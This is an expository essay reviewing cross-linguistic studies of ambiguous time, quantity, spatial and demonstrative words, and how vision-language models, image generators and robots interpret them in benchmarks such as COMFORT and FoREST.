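Suppose on a Thursday a manager tells a scheduling assistant, "Move Wednesday's ten o'clock with Dana forward two days." The manager means Friday. The assistant takes "forward" to mean earlier, changes the calendar entry to Monday and sends Dana a new invitation. It then replies, "Done. I've moved the meeting forward two days."

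The confirmation repeats the manager's own words, so it fits both the manager's reading and the assistant's, and the manager has no reason to object. Dana sees a definite date and accepts it. Unless the manager checks the calendar, nobody notices the mistake until ten on Monday, when Dana is waiting alone. If the manager had meant Monday and the assistant had chosen Friday, the manager would have been the one waiting. In either case, if the confirmation had named the day, the manager would have seen the mistake in time to fix it.

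People can make the same mistake without an assistant. If people use "forward" the same way they understand it, two randomly chosen Americans will disagree half the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.5), and two Germans will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Since 80% of Swedes choose Friday, a German and a Swede will disagree 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The last figure assumes that both keep the habits of their own languages when they speak a shared one, which these experiments didn't test.

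### When night begins and how much "some" is

Communities differ somewhat in the hours they assign to parts of the day. Shwartz (2022), in *Good Night at 4 pm?!*, asked online workers in the United States, India, Brazil and Italy when morning, noon, afternoon, evening and night start and end. The four groups largely agreed about morning and noon but agreed less about afternoon and evening. On average, night began at 6:59 pm for the Americans, 6:22 pm for the Italians, 4:49 pm for the Indians and 3:16 pm for the Brazilians.

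Many of the Brazilian workers explained that Portuguese uses one word, *noite*, for both evening and night, so the Brazilian figure doesn't mean that they expect darkness in mid-afternoon. Averages of clock times can also mislead, because a few answers of "1 am" can pull the average down sharply if the calculation treats them as hour 1. The Indian figure describes a country rather than a single language, since only 16% of the Indian workers gave Hindi as their native language and 35% gave Tamil.

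Greetings on Twitter provide a check on a much larger scale. *Grounding the Semantics of Part-of-Day Nouns Worldwide using Twitter* (Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2018) found that people posted "good afternoon" at an average time between 1 and 2 pm in English-speaking and South Asian countries, but around 3 or 4 pm in Mediterranean ones. The average for "good night" was 7:49 pm in Britain, 9:10 pm in Canada, and later in southern Europe. The time of a greeting doesn't always show what its time word means, since French speakers say *bonjour* all day. Still, the gap of about two hours for "good afternoon" is enough to affect how people read a request such as "call me in the early afternoon".

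Language communities also agree on some quantity words and differ on others. Stateva, Stepanov and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Linguistic Variation in the Meaning of Quantifiers*, gave 108 speakers of English, French, German and Slovenian short descriptions with exact numbers, and asked how well sentences with words such as "some" and "most" fitted them. "Half", "most" and "almost all" covered much the same range in all four languages, and so did "few" in the three where the researchers tested it. But English speakers accepted "some" for anything from about 3% to 80% of a group, while speakers of the other languages accepted their equivalents only up to just under half. If 70 out of 100 files are damaged, "some of the files are damaged" is acceptable in English, but a French reader of the usual translation, *quelques*, would expect fewer than 50 damaged files.

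In a second experiment, Stateva and colleagues asked French and English speakers to match a sentence with one of two pictures. When the sentence said that a character had "some" of the objects, one picture showed the character with two of the six objects and the other showed the character with all six. French speakers chose the picture with two objects 92% of the time, and English speakers chose it 57% of the time. When the sentence said "only some", both groups chose that picture more than 90% of the time. The samples were small, at about 30 people per language, but a gap of 35 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

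### Differences between communities and between individuals

A wrong default does the most damage when most people in one community choose a reading that most people in another reject. For example, an assistant that always took "moved forward" to mean the earlier date would be right for at least nine in ten of the German and Chinese participants but wrong for about four in five Swedes. The difference between Americans and Tongans is only six points, far smaller than the disagreement within each group.

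Knowing a user's country therefore improves a guess about the intended date only slightly. Across equal numbers of people from Germany, the United States, China and Tonga, always choosing the earlier date would be right 70% of the time. Choosing each country's majority reading would raise this only to 73%, because no single default can suit an evenly split population. The country is more useful for judging how far to trust the default, which is a great deal for a German user and hardly at all for an American.

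For "some", a mismatch between English and French matters only when the true share is between about 50% and 80%. For parts of the day, a mismatch matters near the boundaries, so "morning" is fairly safe and "tonight" is less so. Individuals also differ, and Shwartz cites earlier work in which professional weather forecasters meant significantly different hours by such words.

With "this" and "that", differences between individuals matter more than most differences between communities. All 29 languages studied distinguish things within reach from things beyond it, and the listener's position had only small effects where researchers detected any. The speaker's location will usually be more useful than their nationality for a robot interpreting "this cup". The main exception is the middle term in languages that have three such words, since Japanese and Korean speakers choose differently at the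 same distance.

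## Which viewpoint do models assume when a spatial request names none?

In 2024, most vision-language models answered ambiguous spatial questions from the camera's viewpoint and used the reflected convention, as did most German and American participants in a study by Beller and colleagues. The main evidence comes from COMFORT, a test that Lee and colleagues ran on nine models. In that test, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, also appeared to keep this reading in languages whose speakers prefer another. The evidence is fairly strong for English but much weaker for other languages, and nobody appears to have repeated the cross-language comparison on a newer model.

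### Two balls and a camera

The first part of COMFORT uses computer-generated pictures of a red ball and a blue ball. The red ball moves 10 degrees around the blue one from each picture to the next, which gives 36 pictures. For each picture, the model answers questions such as "From the camera's viewpoint, is the red ball in front of the blue ball?" With four spatial phrases and five versions of the scene, the English test has 720 questions.

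Naming the camera as the viewpoint specifies the viewer but not the projection convention. A model that uses reflection should answer yes to "in front of" when the red ball is closer to the camera than the reference object, while a model that uses translation should answer yes when the ball is farther from the camera.

Language models tend to say yes too often, so Lee and colleagues looked at probabilities as well as answers. They divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", then rescaled the results so that a model's lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1. They compared each value with a target:

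target = (cos θ + 1) ÷ 2

Here θ is the angle between the red ball's actual position and the position that fits the phrase perfectly under a given convention. The target is 1 at the perfect position, 0.5 at right angles to it and 0 on the opposite side. The error is the square root of the average squared gap between the model's values and the targets.

Suppose a perfectly reflected model has to judge "in front of" for four positions:

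| Position of the red ball | Model's value | Reflected target | Translated target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near side | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Viewer's right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Far side | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Viewer's left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The error is 0 against the reflected targets. Against the translated targets, the squared gaps are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.5, so the error is about 0.71. Lee and colleagues multiply their scores by 100, which makes this 71.

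Reflection and translation agree about left and right, so a model that always uses reflection would have an error of 0 against both for those two phrases. Averaged over all four phrases, its error would be 0 against reflection and about 35 against translation. It would also be about 35 against rotation, which agrees with reflection about front and back but not about left and right. Random answers have an error of about 46 against any convention, so a model that never uses translation can still have a lower error against it than random answers do. Identifying a model's preference therefore requires comparing its errors across conventions.

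GPT-4o fitted reflection best, with an error of 27.4, compared with 49.7 for translation and 55.5 for rotation. The gap between reflection and translation was widest for "in front of" and "behind", the phrases on which the two differ. For "in front of", the error was 32.0 under reflection and 73.6 under translation, and for "behind" it was 28.2 and 75.7. Five other models also fitted reflection best. The remaining three, all from the BLIP family, showed no clear preference and scored close to random.

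Even GPT-4o was not fully consistent. Its performance dropped sharply and varied a lot between versions of the scene when the red ball was directly behind the blue one, where a model using the reflected convention should most strongly favor "behind". Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that other conventions also influence the model.

These results fit the majority reading in both Germany and the United States, so they can't show which country's default a model has. The two groups differed mainly in how many people preferred translation, and a best-fitting convention doesn't measure such proportions.

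### Objects with a front of their own

The second part of COMFORT replaces the blue ball with an object that has a front, such as a car, a chair or a dog. A basketball moves around it, and a woman stands in the scene as a possible listener. The basic question, such as "Is the basketball to the left of the car?", names no viewpoint, so the model could use the camera's left, the car's or the woman's. The car faces the left or right edge of the picture and the woman faces right, so a model that uses either of their viewpoints gives clearly different answers from one that uses the camera's.

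The same six models preferred the camera's viewpoint. GPT-4o's error was 35.1 measured against the camera's viewpoint, 50.9 against the object's and 51.3 against the woman's. A model that followed the camera's viewpoint perfectly would score 0 for the camera and 50 for each of the others, because their axes lie at right angles to the camera's.

GPT-4o's preference for the viewer's frame, here the camera's, came mostly from "left" and "right". For "to the left of", its error was 34.7 under the camera's reading and 59.3 under the object's. For "behind", the object's reading fitted slightly better, with an error of 36.7 against 38.3 for the camera's. Saying that GPT-4o uses the viewer's frame therefore leaves out a difference between phrases, much as it would for people.

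A model's preference for the camera's viewpoint is also poor evidence of a borrowed default. Most people in all four of Beller and colleagues' populations used the viewer's frame even when the reference object had a front, so a camera-based answer matches the majority in each. The ball questions distinguish these populations better.

### When the question names another viewpoint

Other versions of the question name the viewpoint, as in "From the car's viewpoint, is the basketball to the left of the car?" GPT-4o answered 78.3% of questions correctly when they named the camera's viewpoint. Its average over all three viewpoints was 60.3%, which implies about 51% for the car's and the woman's. Lee and colleagues report that every model scored close to chance (50%) on those two.

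An accuracy of 50% could come from guessing, or from ignoring the instruction and always answering from the camera's viewpoint. The region that counts as "left" covers half of the circle around the object. Because the car's axes are at right angles to the camera's, the two "left" regions overlap in a quarter of the circle, and another quarter lies outside both. The camera's answer is correct for the car in those two quarters, and so about half of the time.

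Naming the object's viewpoint reduced GPT-4o's error against that viewpoint from 50.9 to about 45, which suggests that the instruction had some effect, but far too little to make the answers reliable. If GPT-4o couldn't adopt the car's viewpoint, its default to the camera's viewpoint is weak evidence of whose usage it learned.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the cause is the pictures and captions that models are trained on. People who describe a picture on a screen use the viewer's left and right, which would give models many examples of the camera's viewpoint and few of any other.

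### The same questions in 109 languages

Lee and colleagues tested only GPT-4o across languages, because the other models did badly on the English questions or had weak multilingual abilities. They translated the questions with Google Translate and kept 109 of 132 candidate languages, dropping those where the model didn't answer yes or no or where translating the questions back into English gave poor results. They tested only the four main positions around the reference object and didn't specify a viewpoint in the questions.

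The reflected camera-based reading fitted best in Tamil and Hausa, as it did in English:

| GPT-4o's error | English | Tamil | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, reflected | 35.8 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Camera, translated | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.0 |
| Camera, rotated | 57.3 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
| Object's own frame | 50.9 | 52.0 | 54.0 |

Lee and colleagues treated rotation as the correct convention for Tamil and translation as the correct one for Hausa. By those standards, GPT-4o wrongly followed the English convention in both languages. It also tended towards a viewer-based reading in nearly all the other languages. In a few, such as Konkani, Kurdish and Amharic, its answers were close to random. Lee and colleagues conclude that English conventions may dominate those of other languages in multilingual models.

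### Does English dominate?

One problem is that the cross-language test appears to use the pictures of cars, chairs and dogs, which have fronts, while the conventions for Hausa and Tamil describe what speakers do with objects that have none. The test follows the set-up of the part of COMFORT that uses these pictures, and its English score of 35.8 is close to the 35.1 reported there. A Hausa speaker who takes "in front of the ball" to mean on its far side might still use a chair's own front. The balls would have been a better test, but Lee and colleagues report results for them only in English.

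Lee and colleagues compared the models with conventions taken from published descriptions and did not question any speakers themselves. The evidence that Tamil speakers usually rotate is thin, so it is hard to count GPT-4o's failure to rotate as a mistake. The evidence for the Hausa convention is better, though Hausa speakers also accept the English-like reading.

Translation was the most common convention among the Shanghai students Beller and colleagues tested, but GPT-4o showed no sign of switching to it in Chinese. Its error against translation was 51.4, hardly lower than the 53.7 in English. However, the students' preference for translation was far from general, and they were describing objects without a front.

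Machine translation adds another uncertainty. Translating a question back into English can reveal a wrong word but can't reveal a difference in convention. A Hausa phrase could come back as "in front of" even if most speakers would take it to mean the far side. The translation may also sound unnatural, and GPT-4o may have understood some languages less well. Its errors for Tamil and Hausa were closer to the random level than its error for English.

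Inability is a less convincing explanation here than it was for the car's viewpoint. To follow the translated convention, GPT-4o only had to recognise the far side of an object and call it "in front". It could recognise the far side of a ball in English, where it answered 87.8% of the questions about "behind" correctly under the reflected convention. Lee and colleagues did not test this in Hausa, for example by asking whether the ball was on the side farther from the camera.

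Even if GPT-4o uses the same convention in every language, that convention may not come from English. German participants used reflection more consistently than Americans did, and Lee and colleagues describe it as the Spanish convention too. They cite a 2014 study by Bohnemeyer's group, which found that speakers of Indigenous languages who knew more Spanish used reflection more in their native language. A model that learns many languages together could also carry a convention from one language into another, and training on captions translated from English could add to this effect. But pictures and captions in any language that favours reflection could produce the same result.

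COMFORT also leaves out fixed bearings, so it doesn't test how models interpret a Tzeltal speaker's request for the uphill cup. The pictures don't show which way is north or uphill, so a model would have to ask or get this information from elsewhere.

The best-supported conclusion is that GPT-4o's reading changed very little with the language of the question. It probably misread some speakers as a result, but we can't tell from the test how many. GPT-4o is several generations old, so these scores shouldn't be taken to describe the models people use in December 2026.

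### Spatial defaults without a picture

When a question is text-only, a model has much less reason to adopt the camera's viewpoint, because there is no image. *FoREST* (Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2025) combines a sentence such as "A cat is to the right of a dog" with the information that the dog is facing the camera. The model then has to give the cat's position from the camera's perspective. The answer is "right" if the sentence means the viewer's right, and "left" if it means the dog's right, because the dog faces the viewer. The test accepts both answers, so a model's choice shows which viewpoint it assumes by default.

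The three models behaved differently on objects like the dog, which have a front but can't contain anything:

| Share of answers that use the viewer's frame | Question asks for the camera's perspective | Question asks for the dog's perspective |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 22% |
| Qwen2-72B | 97% | 9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48% | 61% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2 seem to prefer the viewer's frame in the first column and the dog's in the second, although the ambiguous sentence is the same. The models could produce this pattern without preferring either viewpoint, by repeating "right" from the sentence. That answer fits the viewer's frame when the question is about the camera and the dog's frame when the question is about the dog. Premsri and Kordjamshidi suspect that Qwen2 was doing this.

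The instructions also mattered. When Premsri and Kordjamshidi gave GPT-4o worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, the share of camera questions it answered using the dog's frame rose from 15% to 58%. When they also had it identify the frame of reference first, the share rose to 74%. A company could therefore change a model's default reading, perhaps without noticing, by changing only the instructions that come before a user's request.

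Premsri and Kordjamshidi also tested sentences that state the viewpoint. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o answered correctly 80% of the time when both the sentence and the question used the camera's viewpoint, but only 45% when it had to convert from the dog's viewpoint to the camera's. Better prompts raised the 45% to between 72% and 76%. When converting from the camera's viewpoint to the dog's, no model scored above 55.5% with any prompt. Some of Llama 3's errors came from swapping left and right. A researcher who saw only those answers might think the model preferred the rotated convention.

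Models can also follow fixed map directions when they should use an agent's viewpoint. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) asked GPT-4o to follow directions from the viewpoint of an agent moving through a text-based grid. In longer sequences, GPT-4o sometimes treated a right turn as a move in a fixed map direction, whichever way the agent was facing. The camera's viewpoint is therefore a default for pictures but not for every kind of spatial task. The latest Gemini model in the study solved several of the tasks completely, so at least some of these failures are limited to older models.

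### Viewpoint reasoning across languages

Two later studies tested spatial reasoning in several languages, but neither measured which viewpoint models assume by default. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on descriptions of household scenes in eight languages. The test, called MentalMap, has questions ranging from simple facts about objects to changes of viewpoint.

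In every language, every model except the smallest scored less than half as well on viewpoint questions as on simple facts. The smallest scored poorly even on the simple facts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, fell from about 89% to about 23% in English. Models did not consistently do better in English on the viewpoint questions. GPT-4o scored 32% in English, 36% in Korean and Arabic, and 25% in German.

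People found these questions hard too. Pan and colleagues gave a sample of them to at least three native speakers of each language, who could not take notes. The speakers got none of the viewpoint questions right in any language. The sample was tiny, but the result makes it risky to treat a low score on this test as a weakness peculiar to models. A low score may mostly reflect how hard it is to keep a described room in mind and rotate it mentally.

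*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found differences of up to 14 percentage points between languages. The differences were largest for relations between objects and smallest for questions that used coordinates, which leave little room for differing conventions. This pattern is consistent with conventions causing part of the gap, but equally consistent with models having learned spatial words better in some languages than in others.

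To separate these explanations, a repeat of the 109-language test would need objects without a front, questions written by native speakers, and answers from people who speak each language. It would also need control questions about the near and far sides to check that the model understood the scene. As of December 2026, no such study of a current model seems to exist.

### Calculating another viewpoint

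If a model can't work out what is to a person's left, separate programs can do the geometry for it. *Allocentric Perceiver* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such programs to find the objects in a picture, estimate their 3D positions and judge which way the reference object faces. It then converts the positions to the reference object's own axes and gives the model the resulting coordinates as text, without the picture.

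Suppose a camera is at (0,0) and a man at (0,2) is facing it. His front points along (0,−1), so his right points along (−1,0). A bag at (−1,2) appears on the left of the picture. Subtracting the man's position from the bag's gives (−1,0), so the bag is one unit to his right. With these coordinates, the model no longer has to simulate the man's viewpoint.

On six kinds of questions that require a change of viewpoint, this method raised the average accuracy of four models by 8 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o rose from 39.8% to 50.8%, and guessing would give 34.0%. Without the method, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.8% and GPT-5-mini 46.1%.

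The questions about an object's left side have only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 44.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.1%. Scores below chance suggest a systematic error, such as answering from the camera's viewpoint, more than a lack of knowledge. With the calculated coordinates, GPT-4o reached 66.3%.

Wang and colleagues also found that hiding the picture from Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered its accuracy on questions from the camera's viewpoint by 14.8 points but raised its accuracy on questions from other viewpoints by 1.1 points. They attribute the difference to training captions that say "left" without indicating whose left, which give the model contradictory descriptions of similar scenes.

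*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did well when another viewpoint matched their own or was directly opposite, but failed at the angles in between. They may have handled the opposite viewpoint, that of a person facing the camera, by simply swapping left and right. A test that uses only people facing the camera would make the models' ability look much more general than it is.

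### Replacing one default with another

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AlloEgo-VLM*, tried to train models to distinguish the two frames. They first asked existing models questions that mentioned no frame. GPT-4o left its frame unstated in 99% of its answers, and Qwen2.5-VL in 95%. The test doesn't show how often a user would have misunderstood the answer.

They then trained Qwen2.5-VL and two other models on about 4,000 examples whose answers describe the scene from both the observer's viewpoint and the reference object's. These answers show the user both readings, but a robot that has to fetch something still needs to choose one.

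In a simulated building, a robot received instructions such as "find the plant right of the sofa". When the sofa faced the robot, it reached the intended plant in none of 10 attempts with the original Qwen2.5-VL and in all 10 with the trained version. Across six scenes, the success rate rose from 57% to 78% with the trained version.

When the reference object had a front, however, Chen and colleagues counted only the object's own right as correct. The instruction doesn't say whose right it means, so they marked a reasonable reading by the original model as wrong. If people speak as Beller and colleagues' participants did, the trained robot's reading would be the minority one in all four populations. The training made the robot better at using the sofa's viewpoint, but using that viewpoint by default could make the robot worse at understanding most users.

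The trained model also did worse than the original in some scenes. When the robot approached a wheelchair from behind, the robot's right and the wheelchair's right were on the same side, so both readings led to the same object. The original model succeeded in all 10 attempts and the trained one in five. Chen and colleagues think the trained model sometimes had trouble judging which way the wheelchair faced.

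### Image generators and robots

Newer image generators still find the camera's viewpoint easier. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?*, tested 22 of them with 1,200 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair ask for the same arrangement, but one describes it from the camera's viewpoint and the other from the viewpoint of an object in the scene. All 22 models had lower average accuracy with the second kind:

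| Accuracy | Camera's viewpoint | Object's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 68.2% | 38.2% |
| Seedream 5.0 | 64.1% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 53.5% | 35.9% |

Because both prompts require the same picture, the gap can't come from an inability to draw the objects or the arrangement. But the prompts specify the frame, so the test measures whether a generator can follow an instruction, not which frame it uses when the prompt names none. Gu and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the prompts to spell out where each object should go, and kept a rewrite only if the picture improved. This raised average accuracy on the object-based prompts only from 25.0% to 29.2%.

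A robot's designers can fix the viewpoint in advance. *MotorMind* (2026) instructs its model to interpret "left" and "right" in a task as the left and right of a fixed camera's picture, unless the task specifies otherwise. The robot's movements use separate axes, so reaching an object on the right of the picture may require a different movement from the one called "right". Fixing the viewpoint makes the system predictable for its engineers, but a user who stands opposite the camera and says "the bowl to the right of the plate" will still get the wrong bowl if they mean their own right, as users in He and colleagues' virtual-reality study tended to.

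A robot can also confuse left and right for reasons that have nothing to do with viewpoint. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) tested the language models inside several robot systems on ten goals, each worded in two ways. One wording began with the object to be moved, and the other began with the reference object. One small model interpreted eight of the ten goals correctly with the first wording but only four with the second. Given the second wording, another model correctly identified a mustard bottle and a box but interpreted the goal as putting the bottle on the wrong side of the box. Comparisons between languages would have to control for the order in which objects are named, because languages differ in which object they usually name first.

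Robots also have more basic problems with other languages. *Beyond English* (2026) found that almost all the robot models it tested did worse with non-English instructions than with English ones. Some did little better than with no instructions at all. A robot that barely understands an instruction in Hausa is unlikely to get as far as choosing between the near and far side of a ball. The study didn't examine frames of reference, and no robot study seems to have compared what speakers of different languages mean by "left", "right" or "in front of".

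## Do models use "this" and "that" as speakers of each language do?

Models mostly do not use "this" and "that" as speakers of each language do. Two studies from 2026 compared models with native speakers, one on understanding these words and the other on choosing them. The models differed from people in both, but not in the way they would if they simply applied English habits to other languages. Many of their answers do not match those of any group of speakers, and some may not reflect any reading.

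### Three plates of fruit

Wang and colleagues, who surveyed 320 English and Chinese speakers about demonstratives, gave people and models the same written puzzles. In one, Ava and Irie stand at opposite ends of a long table that holds three plates of fruit, one near Ava, one near Irie and one in the middle. The reader plays Ava, who says, "Eat that plate of fruit." Once the plate is empty, the reader has to say which fruit is left, choosing one or more of the three positions or "all of the above".

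The answer reveals which plate the reader took Ava to mean:

- If she meant the plate near Irie, the fruit near Ava and in the middle is left.
- If she meant the plate near herself, the fruit near Irie and in the middle is left.
- If she meant the middle plate, the fruit at both ends is left.

All three plates can't remain under any reading of "that", because someone has just eaten one. Wang and colleagues made the question indirect to discourage guessing, but this means a strange answer can come either from an unusual reading of "that" or from failing to track what is left.

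The five puzzles used different objects and verbs. Each had four versions, since either Ava or Irie could speak and either could say "this" or "that". In other wordings, "my" and "your" replaced the demonstratives or appeared alongside them. Each participant answered 20 questions with one type of wording, which produced 6,400 answers. Only 40 people per language saw "this" and "that" on their own, so the main comparison rests on 1,600 answers from 80 people.

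### What English and Chinese speakers answered

The table gives the share of answers that fit the textbook meaning, in which "this" is the plate nearest the speaker and "that" is the one at the far end:

| Instruction | Plate eaten | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This plate", said by the reader's character | Nearest the reader | 76.5% | 84.5% |
| "That plate", said by the reader's character | Nearest the other person | 81.5% | 52.0% |
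| "This plate", said by the other person | Nearest the other person | 62.5% | 86.0% |
| "That plate", said by the other person | Nearest the reader | 64.0% | 53.0% |

Most of the remaining answers chose the plate at the opposite end. When Irie said "this plate", 37.0% of the English answers but only 9.5% of the Chinese answers took it to mean the plate near Ava, as if Ava had spoken. Chinese speakers were divided over *nà* ("that"). When their own character said it, 44.5% of the answers picked the plate right next to that character.

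Wang and colleagues link this to a theory that Chinese speakers rely more on shared context and English speakers more on explicit wording, but they did not test that explanation. Some Chinese speakers may use *nà* as a neutral word for an object at any distance, as Coventry and colleagues suggested for words like "that".

The English figures may partly reflect inattention. When Irie said "my plate", 18.5% of the English answers were the plate near Ava, compared with 2.0% of the Chinese ones. "My" can't refer to the listener's plate in either language, so the people who gave these answers had probably overlooked who was speaking. If a similar share of the people who saw "this" made the same mistake, it would explain about half of the 37.0%. The two groups also came from different recruitment platforms, and one may have attracted more careful participants than the other.

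English speakers take the listener's viewpoint when the situation encourages it. Gudde, Collier and Coventry (2026), in *Spatial Demonstratives and Perspective Taking in English and Japanese*, repeated the disk-naming memory game with the participant and the experimenter taking turns to place the disks. With this extra interaction, speakers of both languages took the other person's position into account more often when choosing a demonstrative. A written puzzle about two strangers involves no interaction, so it may make English speakers look more self-centred than they are in conversation.

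### What the models answered

Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 Max the same questions, ten times each. Each percentage for a model is therefore based on 50 answers from five scenes. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may answer differently.

The models often chose "all of the above", the one answer that can't be true. They did so 49% of the time on average, ranging from 12% to 84% depending on the model, the language and the version of the puzzle. People chose it in 1% of the English answers to one version and never in the others.

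The models' answers were closest to people's when the reader's own character said "this". GPT-5.1, for example, picked the nearest plate 80% of the time in both languages, counting answers that left out the middle plate. It did much worse on "that".

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models showed no cultural differences between English and Chinese. They cite Gemini, whose share of textbook readings differed by at most six percentage points between the languages in any version. They also note that the models, like English speakers, did better when their own character spoke. They suggest that models may reason in an English-oriented way even when they answer in Chinese.

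### An English default or nobody's default

Similar answers in both languages don't show that a model follows English usage. It could equally be following Chinese usage, or neither. A model with an English default would answer the Chinese questions as English speakers answer the English ones. The best place to look for this is the other person's "this", where the two populations differ clearly:

| Other person's "this" | That person's viewpoint: English | Chinese | Reader's viewpoint: English | Chinese | "All of the above": English | Chinese |
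|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.5% | 86% | 37% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 26% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 0% | 16% | 60% | 12% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 40% | 0% | 2% | 58% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10% | 10% | 4% | 10% | 40% | 68% |
| Qwen3 Max | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 76% | 70% |

These figures include answers that left out the middle plate. No model reproduces the English pattern in Chinese. Gemini fits the English-centred account best because, like English speakers, it did worse whenever the other person spoke. But its mistakes were different. English speakers who didn't take Irie's viewpoint answered from Ava's, while Gemini almost always switched to "all of the above".

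GPT-5.1 resembles neither population. In this version it never answered from its own character's viewpoint, which both groups of people sometimes did. It did worst on "that" in both languages. Chinese speakers were also divided over "that", but they split between the two ends of the table, whereas GPT-5.1 hardly ever chose the plate nearest the speaker.

Claude's answers depended on the language, but in the opposite direction from people's. It took the other person's viewpoint in 62% of its English answers and in none of its Chinese ones. In Chinese it mostly said that only the fruit near the other person was left, which suggests it used its own character's viewpoint, though it may sometimes have mistakenly named the plate that had been eaten.

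DeepSeek is the clearest case of a default that almost nobody shares. In three of the four English versions, it answered 38% to 44% of the time that the fruit at both ends remained. Wang and colleagues treat this answer as incoherent because one end is near and the other far, but it is correct if "that plate" means the middle one, which is a possible reading. At most 3% of people chose this answer in any version. DeepSeek also chose it much less often in Chinese, so it is hard to explain as a default carried over from English.

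The evidence therefore supports the finding that these models don't follow the differences between English and Chinese speakers, but not the further claim that they follow English speakers. Their most common answer overall, "all of the above", isn't characteristic of any group of speakers.

### Doubt or confusion

"All of the above" may not reflect a reading of "that". The format had no option for "it depends which plate she meant", so an uncertain model might have picked "all of the above" to indicate that any of the plates could be left. The instructions asked for a brief reason, which could have revealed this uncertainty, but Wang and colleagues based their comparison on the chosen options.

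They argue that a cautious strategy would itself show a lack of understanding, because it accepts mutually exclusive options. This doesn't follow, because a listener can know that "this" and "that" contrast and still be unsure which of two distant plates a speaker meant. The answer would still be a poor way to express doubt, since it tells the user that nobody has eaten anything.

The questions with "my" and "your" help to separate doubt from confusion, because they leave little room for doubt. If models chose "all of the above" only because of doubt about demonstratives, they should almost never have chosen it for these questions. They chose it about 24% of the time in English and 21% in Chinese, roughly half as often as for "this" and "that". Doubt may therefore explain part of the problem, but the models also had trouble unrelated to demonstratives.

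When the Chinese wording combined the two cues, as in "that plate of yours", 74% to 94% of GPT-5.1's answers matched the one nearly all Chinese speakers gave, so it could evidently keep track of the plates once it knew which one the speaker meant. DeepSeek still chose "all of the above" in 38% to 62% of its answers to these questions, so its answers are weak evidence of how it interprets demonstratives.

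Models aren't drawn to "all of the above" in every test. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) added it as a fifth option to ordinary multiple-choice questions and found that the ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.99 between their scores with and without it. This suggests that something about the plates puzzle made the option attractive, although a small shift shared by all models would also leave the ranking stable.

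The rate also seems unstable. Gemini chose "all of the above" in about 7% of its English answers in a preliminary test on 20 questions, but in about 47% in the main study, which used the same instructions and all 80 questions. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found similar instability in surveys of cultural values, where reversing the order of the options often changed models' answers more than people's answers differed between nationalities. A better test of demonstratives would ask directly which plate the speaker meant, vary the order of the options and include "I can't tell" as an option.

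### Choosing the right word

Deciding when to say "that plate" is a different skill from understanding it. Watanabe and colleagues tested this skill by turning the memory game into computer-generated pictures, with the disk 0.25, 1.50 or 2.75 metres from the viewer. As in the original game, the model names the disk in three words, such as "this red circle". The test has 20 pictures for each distance and instructions in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

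The four models were two sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL. Because anyone can download these models, Watanabe and colleagues could read the probability each model assigned to each demonstrative and compare it with the human choices that Coventry and colleagues had recorded.

In Japanese, people mostly choose *kono* for the nearest disk, *sono* for the middle one and *ano* for the farthest. At every distance, three of the models favoured *sono* and the fourth, Qwen3-VL 32B, favoured *kono*. Except for Qwen3-VL 32B in Japanese, the models gave less than 5% of the probability to the words for distant things, *ano* in Japanese and *jeo* in Korean. The models could not have learned to use *sono* for a disk 25 centimetres away by copying English, which has no middle term, or by copying Japanese speakers.

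Watanabe and colleagues measured how far each model was from people on a scale where 0 means identical choices and 1 means no overlap. They had enough data to calculate an average for 15 combinations of model and language. In 13 of these, picking a demonstrative at random, with equal chances for each, would have come closer to human usage than the model did. The two exceptions were Qwen3-VL 8B in English and Qwen3-VL 32B in Chinese, and the second is less impressive than it looks:

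| Distance from human choices | Disk at 0.25 m | 1.50 m | 2.75 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, English | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, Chinese | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, Chinese | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Chinese speakers nearly always use *zhè* ("this") for the nearest disk and *nà* for the farthest. Because there are only two words, a score close to 1 means the model almost always picked the word people avoid. At every distance, the smaller model must therefore have said *zhè* and the larger one *nà*, so the larger model matched people at the far end of the table only because it always said *nà*.

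These results also count against the idea that models default to English usage in other languages. In English, the smaller Qwen model switched from "this" to "that" as the disk moved away. Chinese also distinguishes near from far, so the model would have matched Chinese speakers quite well if it had used the same pattern in Chinese. It failed to match them because it did not use that pattern.

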